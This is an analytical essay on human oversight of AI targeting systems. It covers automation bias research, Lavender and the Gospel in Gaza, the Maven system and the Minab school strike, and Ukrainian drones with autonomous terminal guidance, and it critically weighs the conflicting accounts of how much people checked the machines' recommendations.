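| Missing what the system did not flag | Nobody responds to a threat, or nobody notices a reason to hold fire | The same, and a wrong action may continue unnoticed |
| Taking over too slowly | Work waits while a person does it by hand | Wrong effects accumulate until a person stops them |

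The last failure is dangerous only when the system acts. An officer whose targeting software crashes may work slowly and badly, but the software does nothing in the meantime. With a system that acts, each second the supervisor needs to understand the situation delays stopping it. The other two failures also occur when a machine only gives advice, so taking away its power to act does not fix them.

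Research on cars shows how this happens. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road. A highly automated car lets the driver do other things. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that drivers who did other things had worse situation awareness with either system than when driving manually. Drivers can look away from the road more easily when the car does more, and they then have to catch up before taking control.

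This failure is the least studied of the three for military agents. Richard and colleagues argue that agents in command and control leave operators less time to intervene, partly because agents that delegate to other agents speed up the work. They did not assess how well people could supervise such agents, which would take experiments on people. They also note that operators can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance is stable enough to measure.

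### Whether the results carry over to trained crews

Most of the people in these experiments were not soldiers. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. The pattern did not differ for the experts, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

In a reply to Kaber, who co-authored four of the 18 experiments, Jamieson and Skraaning express a more basic reservation about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They prefer to study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. If they are right, a commander cannot use a tau from a simulator to predict how many wrong targets a particular staff will approve.

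Trained crews could do better than the participants in these experiments. They know their equipment, and the results for advanced programmers suggest that skill in the underlying task helps reviewers find errors. In the aircraft task, a rule settled which answer was right, at least in the easier rounds, and participants risked nothing by being wrong. An officer judging whether a building is a headquarters has no such rule but has strong reasons to be careful.

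Other differences between the laboratory and the field could make crews worse than the participants at catching bad advice. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was right or wrong at random, so participants often received bad advice. Four of the six programming tasks contained a fault. Soldiers would not keep a system that failed so often, and they may stop looking for errors in one that seldom fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

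Reviewers can therefore undo some of the benefit of a more accurate machine by missing a larger share of its errors. Suppose engineers halve a system's error rate from 2% to 1%, and reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, miss 80% of them instead of 50%. The share of all recommendations that are wrong but approved then falls only from 1% to 0.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system's error rate alone is a poor guide to how many errors get through.

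A survey cannot reproduce the fear and fatigue of combat, or an enemy who is trying to be misidentified. The later Patriot trials that Hawley described are probably the closest thing to a test on real crews, but he gave no measured error rates, so they support the laboratory results only in a general way.

### Explanations, delay and training

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising their agent's work. Participants found errors least often when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process, although an explanation should in principle let a reviewer see where a recommendation went wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

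The researchers then built a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (a gain of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, but a military reviewer who became faster and more confident without becoming more accurate would approve more recommendations per hour and let through more errors.

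Making people wait is the remedy with the least direct evidence. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not show that a forced delay would have helped those who missed it, since some participants may have taken longer because they had already noticed something odd and needed time to fix it. None of the experiments with aircraft or agents varied review time alone, although reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza make it important to know whether longer reviews help.

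A military staff could also require reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered first, so those experiments may understate how often people follow bad advice when they see the recommendation at the start, as they do with a list of proposed targets. Answering first would take up much of the time that the software saves, because someone would have to examine each case from scratch.

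Training looks more promising, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching, which includes AI, may explain the cadets' lower error rate. They did not assign training at random, and they say they cannot prove the cause. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians, and took the survey three years later. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups may have differed in ways the survey did not measure.

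Seeing the machine fail may also help, though perhaps not for long. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Every participant got this feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, but if the pattern is real, the effect of seeing a failure wears off after a single success. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people by deliberately exposing them to a first failure.

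Armed forces can at least control their users more tightly than a software company can. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that testing, doctrine and rigorous training give them an advantage in managing automation bias. She also warns that putting a person in the loop can make accidents more likely. Her example is the F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual still tells them to watch the launch closely. The Navy can give the computer control because it can test such a narrow task many times. An enemy cannot disguise the runway, but it can affect a target list by influencing what the sensors see.

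## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: recommendations approved in seconds

A target list can be wrong even when no enemy is attempting deception, because some civilians' behaviour resembles a fighter's. The Israeli military has used two target-recommendation systems in the Gaza Strip. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Neither can fire a weapon, and even Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, describes Lavender as a data processing system.

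Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said they had worked with AI targeting tools in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The military rejects much of their account.

### From data to strike

The Gospel is older and less well documented than Lavender. The Israeli military says that the system combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research, and that it first used the system in an operation in 2021 (IDF, 2024). *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the system's inputs as drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and the movements of individuals and groups.

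Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in one day in May 2021. That is 730 times the old daily rate, though Kochavi was describing a single day and, as GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out, counting proposed targets, not strikes.

According to +972's sources, Lavender started from people the army already believed to be in the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics and gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but suggests features for such a machine, including sharing a chat group with a known militant and often changing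 phones or addresses. People who have lost their homes in wartime also change phones and addresses often.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock discuss their study of Lavender and describe the system's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain some confirmed militants and many people whose status is unconfirmed. A high rating therefore means that someone resembles the known cases, but it is not direct evidence of what that person has done.

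Staff then chose a cut-off, and Lavender marked everyone above it. One senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that staff lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets, and that the list peaked at about 37,000 people. An officer checked each marked person, and tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when that person entered his home. Other staff estimated how many civilians would die and chose a bomb. The sources said this was usually an unguided bomb for junior suspects, because guided bombs were expensive and scarce.

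### Two accounts of the human check

The IDF says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs each strike's military value against the harm it would do to civilians before deciding whether to carry it out. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an Israeli military source adds that legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan.

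+972's sources described much less review for junior suspects. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was correct for about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt its results without looking at the raw intelligence. The only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

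These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, since one mostly describes rules and the other describes what some officers did for a few weeks. But they can't both be complete, because the military says its rules never allowed what the officers say they were told to do.

Both sides' accounts are open to some doubt. In a 2023 lecture, an Israeli officer who ran Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. Such a system is more than a database, though the passages +972 quotes don't name Lavender, and the officer stressed that people made the final decisions. +972's sources also disagree somewhat. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but others said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks in. Either the period of near-automatic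 approval was short, or some officers had relaxed their checks before this was formally allowed.

### What fits into 20 seconds

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 people an hour, and approving all 37,000 would take about 206 hours. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and 60 would take 20 minutes.

A reviewer can recognise a female voice in twenty seconds. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the phone meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. The check therefore caught some real errors, but B. said the most common one was a militant giving his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which listening to a voice can't reveal. When Lavender had wrongly marked a man, the human check missed the error close to 100% of the time.

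The army could not have investigated everyone on the list as thoroughly as it had once investigated senior commanders, but it could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each person. Ten minutes per person would have taken about 6,200 hours, or eight working days for 100 analysts, and RUSI describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. Investigating each person for a full day would have taken 100 analysts about a year.

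The time pressure also differed from that on a Patriot crew, which had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be on its way. Lavender's suspects stayed on a tracking list until they came home, so somebody could have rechecked a name in the meantime without delaying the strike.

One of +972's sources defended the practice, saying that nobody in war has time to build a case against every junior fighter, so an army accepts some margin of error. B. trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The second argument has some force, since grief and anger distort judgement, but it is a reason to use the software, not to skip the review. On the first argument, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack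 of time to excuse not taking legally required precautions.

### Why 3,700 is not a death toll

If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. It is a rough estimate of mistaken labels, and it could be far from the number of people who died because of them:

- The 37,000 were people on a list at its peak. B. said that the strikes killed thousands, and +972 gives no count of how many people on the list the army attacked.
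- The 10% comes from one sample. If it held 300 people, the usual margin of error would run from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.
- The error rate would probably have risen whenever staff lowered the cut-off, because the people they added resembled known militants less.
- The sources disagreed about who counted as a militant. One asked whether a former member did, or an unpaid helper.
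- The figure leaves out everyone who died in the same building as a marked man.

If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the more than two million civilians in Gaza, it was wrong about roughly one civilian in 600, not one in ten. Those errors still made up 10% of its list because civilians so greatly outnumber militants. Friendly aircraft were a large share of Patriot's few engagements in 2003 for the same reason, since they far outnumbered enemy targets.

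### Deciding without firing

After the voice check, people still had to decide whether the man was at home, how many civilians were with him, which bomb to use and whether to approve the strike. They made all of these decisions on the assumption that he was a militant. A commander judging proportionality compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage of killing the target. Killing a shopkeeper brings no military advantage, but if Lavender has marked him as a fighter, the commander sees the same figures as for a real one.

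Later reviewers could therefore cancel a strike because it would kill too many people, but they could not notice a mistaken identity unless somebody reexamined the evidence. According to the officers, nobody was required to do so. In that case, the software would have determined what happened to most wrongly marked men, although it controlled no weapon. If lawyers did review the intelligence behind each junior target, as the military source told JNS, the software had much less influence. This is the most important factual disagreement between the two sides, and only the targeting files could resolve it.

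Automation bias may have played a part, but the officers said the army had told them they didn't need to check.

Their account also includes failures in which Lavender may have identified the man correctly. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, a soldier recalls the bombing of an apartment after a father had gone out and left his phone behind. According to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), his two young daughters were at home, and the soldier said both died.

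### The limits that commanders set

The film's title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, the number of civilians planners expect a strike to kill. Two of +972's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. remembered the figure dropping to five after a week and then rising again. The sources also said the army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one senior commander.

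The New York Times independently reported similar limits in December 2024, drawing on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. A second order the next day, as Ynet summarises it, capped the total at 500 civilians a day, and the military lifted that cap two days later. The orders are better evidence of the casualty limits than anonymous testimony, but they don't show how carefully anyone checked Lavender's results.

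The IDF says critics have misunderstood the numbers. It told the newspaper that a threshold determines how senior the approving officer must be, and that every strike still needs its own assessment. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends such thresholds as a precaution, because they send the riskiest decisions to higher commanders. In The Times of Israel's *The airstrikes we canceled*, an Israeli Air Force reservist writes that when the estimate was high, planners chose a smaller munition, changed the timing or called off the strike.

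Under a limit of 20, a strike with 25 expected deaths goes to a senior officer and one with 15 goes to a mid-ranking officer. The limit is a safeguard if the mid-ranking officer weighs each case, but it authorises the deaths in advance if he approves everything below it. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets, which would push officers towards approving everything. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought that officers might have read the daily cap as a quota. A published count of the proposals below the limit that officers rejected would help to show whether they weighed each case.

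The film adds testimony from 24 anonymous soldiers, some of it better supported than the rest. Its most shocking figure, a strike approved with 500 expected civilian deaths, comes from one interviewee without supporting information, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. The military denies ever planning such a strike. According to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to ‘NAZA’ documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), the military also says that the real limits on expected civilian deaths were much lower than the 200 the film reports for senior commanders, but doesn't give them. It argues that most of the interviewees saw only the early stages of planning. The film-makers reply that some interviewees took part in final approvals, and say they checked the testimony against classified documents.

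### Software errors and human choices

If the officers' account is right, better software would have prevented only some of the harm.

| What went wrong | What it depended on | Would a perfect classifier have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked a man who had nothing to do with Hamas | The model, its data and the cut-off | Yes |
| Lavender marked police or civil defence workers | How broadly the army defined a militant | No, if the definition included them |
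| A bomb hit a home after the target had left | Phone tracking and the lack of a last check | No |
| A family died with a real militant | The decision to strike homes, the type of bomb and the casualty limit | No |

Suppose an army kills 100 marked men by bombing their homes, 10 of them wrongly marked, and each strike also kills five civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians in total, including the 10 wrongly marked men. A perfect classifier would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and reduce civilian deaths to 450. Keeping the flawed classifier but halving the other civilian deaths per strike would reduce them to 260.

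Woodcock and Rehak make a cruder version of this calculation. They say that for 100 targets the system was set to cause at least 1,500 civilian deaths, but this treats the upper limit of 15 deaths per strike as the expected toll, and many homes would have held fewer than 15 people.

The invented example assumes 100 strikes, but Lavender may have done most of its harm by increasing the number of strikes. In earlier wars, the army's list of people it could kill in their homes included a few dozen senior commanders. After 7 October, it decided to include every member of Hamas's military wing, and according to the sources it turned to software because analysts couldn't find so many people by hand. Commanders made that decision, but they could have carried out much less of it without something like Lavender.

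### What the army could learn from its mistakes

Officers who only listened for a man's voice would have rejected few names however badly Lavender performed, so they could not have learned from the rejection rate that it was failing. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model during operations. A later +972 investigation alleged that the army recorded everyone it killed on the algorithm's recommendation as a terrorist, according to a summary by TRT Haber, Turkey's state broadcaster, whose coverage is openly hostile to Israel. If so, the army's records would have made Lavender look more accurate than it was.

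The military says it reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. TRT Haber, again summarising +972, reports that about 150 cases had been examined by August 2026 and that no senior officer had been put on trial. The two figures may count different things, and neither shows how many of the strikes began with Lavender or the Gospel. Human Rights Watch said in its 2024 statement on the military's digital tools that it had not been possible to document when and where the army used them.

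## Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign: how tempo turns advice into execution

Lavender produced names, and Israeli staff then worked out where each man was, which bomb to use and when to strike. The US military's Maven Smart System puts most of those steps on one screen. A person still gives the order, so Maven is a decision support system, but that person can go from recommendation to order in a few clicks.

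The United States relied on Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. US forces hit a primary school in the town of Minab that day.

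### From detection to order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to search drone video for possible threats. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System now shows drone video, satellite images, radar data and other intelligence on a shared map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

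The Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, and the system's other known functions suggest this sequence:

1. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in live video and puts a yellow box around it.
2. An analyst checks the model's label.
3. A user selects the target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The user can compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike.
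4. The user picks one and orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result through the same system.

A person therefore confirms the label, chooses the target, chooses the weapon and gives the order. Other people normally review a target as well. Bloomberg's investigation of the Minab strike, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews among those traditionally involved. Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews.

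Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Each transfer gave somebody a reason to look at the target again, though nobody designed the transfers as safety checks. Using a shared screen may remove both the delay and that reason to look again.

LLMs speed the work up further. According to press reports cited by CSIS, Maven used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war. An LLM can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official at the agency that produced Maven's vision models said LLMs had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

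CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It offers some evidence that decisions are faster but no measure of how good they are, such as how often reviewers reject a proposal or how often a strike hits the wrong place.

### What the Pentagon's figures measure

The official figures come from Stanley's (2026) *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee in May. He wrote that in just weeks, Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces "to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" and to compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, he wrote that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Centcom's region had fallen from weeks to hours.

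Stanley doesn't define either measure of time. A reasonable guess is that the seconds refer to work on a single target inside the software, perhaps from detection to a proposed strike. Synchronising probably means fitting a whole list of targets to the available aircraft, missiles and launch times across several headquarters. Both figures could then be true, because a target could become a proposal within seconds and then wait hours for its place in the plan.

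Neither figure measures review time, since a proposal that waits for hours could get a long check, a short one or none. A more relevant figure comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab. They told Bloomberg that in earlier conflicts staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which includes judging how each target fits the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they said, staff did much of this work in several minutes with Maven.

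The number of strikes is weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, but planners had listed many of them before the war began, and large staffs can work in parallel.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, and an assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the corps' goal as 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That is over three times as long as the Israeli officer B. said he spent on a name from Lavender, but still too short to look into where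 the intelligence came from.

### Why a force wants to be fast

If a missile launcher stays in one place for ten minutes after firing and the staff need thirty to approve a strike, careful review finishes too late to protect anyone, because the launcher has already moved and can fire again.

Delay can also get a force's own troops killed. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the Army's report described the opening attacks on American bases as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. The six deaths are weak evidence that faster targeting saves lives, because nobody detected the drone and survivors blamed poor fortifications. A better argument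 that Maven protects troops may be that it allows smaller staffs, since a headquarters of 20 people is harder to find than one of 2,000 and puts fewer lives at risk.

One argument for automating routine work is that it leaves more time for hard decisions, but that depends on how many targets the commander asks for. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, that gave an analyst 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift. If the software halves the time needed to gather the data and the number of targets stays the same, the analyst has about five hours for analysis. If the commander asks for twice as many targets instead, gathering still takes 97% of the shift, and the analyst has the same 18 minutes for twice as many targets.

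Software that saves time can make review better or worse, depending on whether reviewers get that time or it goes into handling more targets. The Pentagon's published figures cover the number of targets and speed, which suggests that much of the saved time went into volume. They do not show how much went into review.

### Five steps from advice to execution

Pressure for speed can change what a decision support system does in practice, even if its software stays the same. If ten reviewers each work a ten-hour shift and together receive 200 proposed targets a day, they can spend 30 minutes on each target.

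The software then starts finding 2,000 targets a day, and review time falls to three minutes. To keep up, the unit starts approving targets in batches, with one click covering 50 buildings of the same type. Reviewers also stop comparing weapons and accept the software's top recommendation by default. Next, the commander authorises strikes on all launchers in a certain area in advance, and launchers there no longer go to a reviewer. Finally, the commander orders that the unit will strike every target on the list at a set hour unless someone objects.

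By the last step, the humans have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and the system's advice takes effect unless they intervene. Each change is a reasonable response to the one before it, and nobody has to decide that the machine should choose the targets. The shift could still be detected in the unit's records.

| Step | Sign that approval is becoming a formality |
|---|---|
| More proposals per reviewer | Review time falls, and reviewers reject a smaller share although the proposals are no better |
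| Approval in batches | Many approvals carry the same time stamp |
| Default options | Reviewers almost always take the top recommendation, even when testers shuffle the ranking |
| Advance authorisation | The unit carries out more strikes than it has individual approvals for |
| Execution unless vetoed | Strikes go ahead when nobody has responded |

The rejection rate is the easiest of these signs to misread, because reviewers who reject one proposal in a thousand may be approving everything or may be checking very accurate software. A unit could find out which by slipping 50 false targets into the list, with a safeguard to remove them before any weapon was assigned. Careful reviewers might catch 25 and inattentive ones two or three. The false targets would have to resemble real errors, such as a barracks that had since become a clinic. A rejection rate that stays flat after a unit adds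 an unreliable data source also suggests that reviewers are not looking at the evidence.

The public evidence about Maven supports only the beginning of this sequence. Officials have described more targets, less time and too much trust in the software. The Pentagon has not published rejection rates or review times for the campaign, and no public account shows that Centcom approved targets in batches or struck them unless somebody objected. The later steps are predictions about what this pressure will lead to. Lavender matches the fourth step more closely, if the Israeli officers are right that the army let them adopt Lavender's results without looking at the intelligence.

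Some military thinkers want people to move from approving to supervising as the pace rises, provided the change is deliberate. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now move faster than unaided people can follow. She would keep a human in the loop for decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, and put humans on the loop where the force needs machine speed. Throughout, people would also influence the system's thresholds and aims.

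A deliberate switch has an advantage over gradual drift because somebody is responsible for it and can reverse it. But it would come when the pace is highest and supervisors have the least time to notice mistakes. It also depends on everyone knowing which arrangement is in force, and the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 apparently did not. Annett offers no trials of her proposal. Her recommendation that the Pentagon measure the quality of decisions is easier to accept, and would require much the same records as the signs in the table.

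### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land once part of a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose naval division was high on Centcom's target list. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to the Los Angeles Times, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

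The database therefore still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the school into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which already showed the school as a separate site in 2018. The military's images may have been older than reported, or staff may not have recognised the changes in them.

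Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who did not know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. If the officials are right, the staff showed automation bias by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was sound, even though nothing in the system was responsible for checking it.

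The error had been in the database for years, so faster decisions did not create it. The school was a fixed site, and someone could have corrected the entry with little effort at any time before the war. Speed made it less likely that anyone would notice the error before it caused irreversible harm. The officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and they described a series of missed opportunities to prevent the strike.

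One missed opportunity was a review by the Pentagon's specialists in reducing civilian harm, who map where civilians live and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by roughly 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and the officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

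A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that early report is right, there may also have been a chance to prevent the second strike by looking at the damage from the first, though no public account shows that anyone tried.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This supports using software in targeting, since a program can compare every entry with recent images, which a tired analyst cannot do. But staff may check less themselves once they know that Maven does it.

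### What the inquiries have established

No published official inquiry has found that a fault in Maven caused the strike on the school. The best-supported causes are old data and people's failure to check it. Unnamed officials also blame over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released the report that would show whether they are right.

| Possible cause | What supports it | How firmly it is established |
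|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date intelligence | Officials on the Pentagon inquiry; satellite images | Well supported, though nobody has explained publicly why the entry went uncorrected |
| Failure to verify the target | The United Nations (UN) investigators' finding; the officials' account | The UN investigators found it, and the US government rejects their report |
| Over-reliance on Maven | The officials' account | Reported, but not in any published finding |
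| A fault in Maven's software | No public evidence; Palantir says there is none | Not established |
| Cuts to civilian-harm staff | The officials' account | The cuts are well documented, but their effect on this strike is uncertain |

Hegseth announced the Pentagon's investigation in March and said a general from outside Centcom would lead it. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force its release.

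In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes the school as "clearly identifiable". The investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out a missile aimed at the base next door that went astray, and points to a mistake in choosing or verifying the target. The investigators also said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

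The UN mission's report is not legally binding, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. None of the published summaries attributes the strike to AI. The report also covers an attack on Lamerd, also on 28 February, in which missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 civilians. Centcom denies responsibility, and no public evidence connects that attack to a Maven recommendation.

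One wrong target among 13,000, an error rate below 0.01%, is not a usable estimate. Minab came to light because many children died in a building that outsiders could identify as a school. A missile that hit an empty warehouse listed as a weapons store would probably have led to no inquiry. To estimate the error rate, the Pentagon would have to recheck a random sample of all the targets, including those where nobody reported harm.

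## Ukrainian drones that complete an attack without a radio link

In the Iran campaign, pressure for speed shortened the human check. In Ukraine, Russian jamming can remove the check by cutting the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often seconds before impact. Many Ukrainian drones now carry software that completes the attack without the link. A person usually still chooses the target, but nobody can call the drone off once the link fails.

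### Why pilots lose the link

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200–300 metres, so a drone tends to lose its radio link just as it nears its target. Hills, buildings and sometimes Ukraine's own jammers also block the signal. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones mostly succeeded 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually succeeded only 30–50% of the time.

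A drone can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and concentrated on fibre-optic ones instead. But no practical cable reaches a target 100 kilometres away. According to Trench Art, large-scale use of AI guidance began with FPV drones in 2025 and spread to longer-range drones in 2026.

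### From lock to impact

Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used guidance systems. An attack with it runs as follows:

1. The pilot enters a PIN to activate the targeting function and flies towards the target area. If jamming interrupts the flight, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through.
2. The pilot searches the video for a target and confirms it by sight.
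3. The pilot switches on the lock, and the software steers the drone to the chosen point.
4. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the path slightly, for example towards thinner armour. If it fails, the drone continues alone.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50–100. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves.

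There is good evidence that Ukrainian drones have completed attacks in combat without a radio link. Russian forces intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video feed, which shows it locking on and continuing after it lost its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot describes a strike from 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, that he says would have been impossible without AI guidance. A press account reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes a drone that lost its link as it dived and still hit a building that human-piloted drones had missed.

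### What the pilot can no longer do

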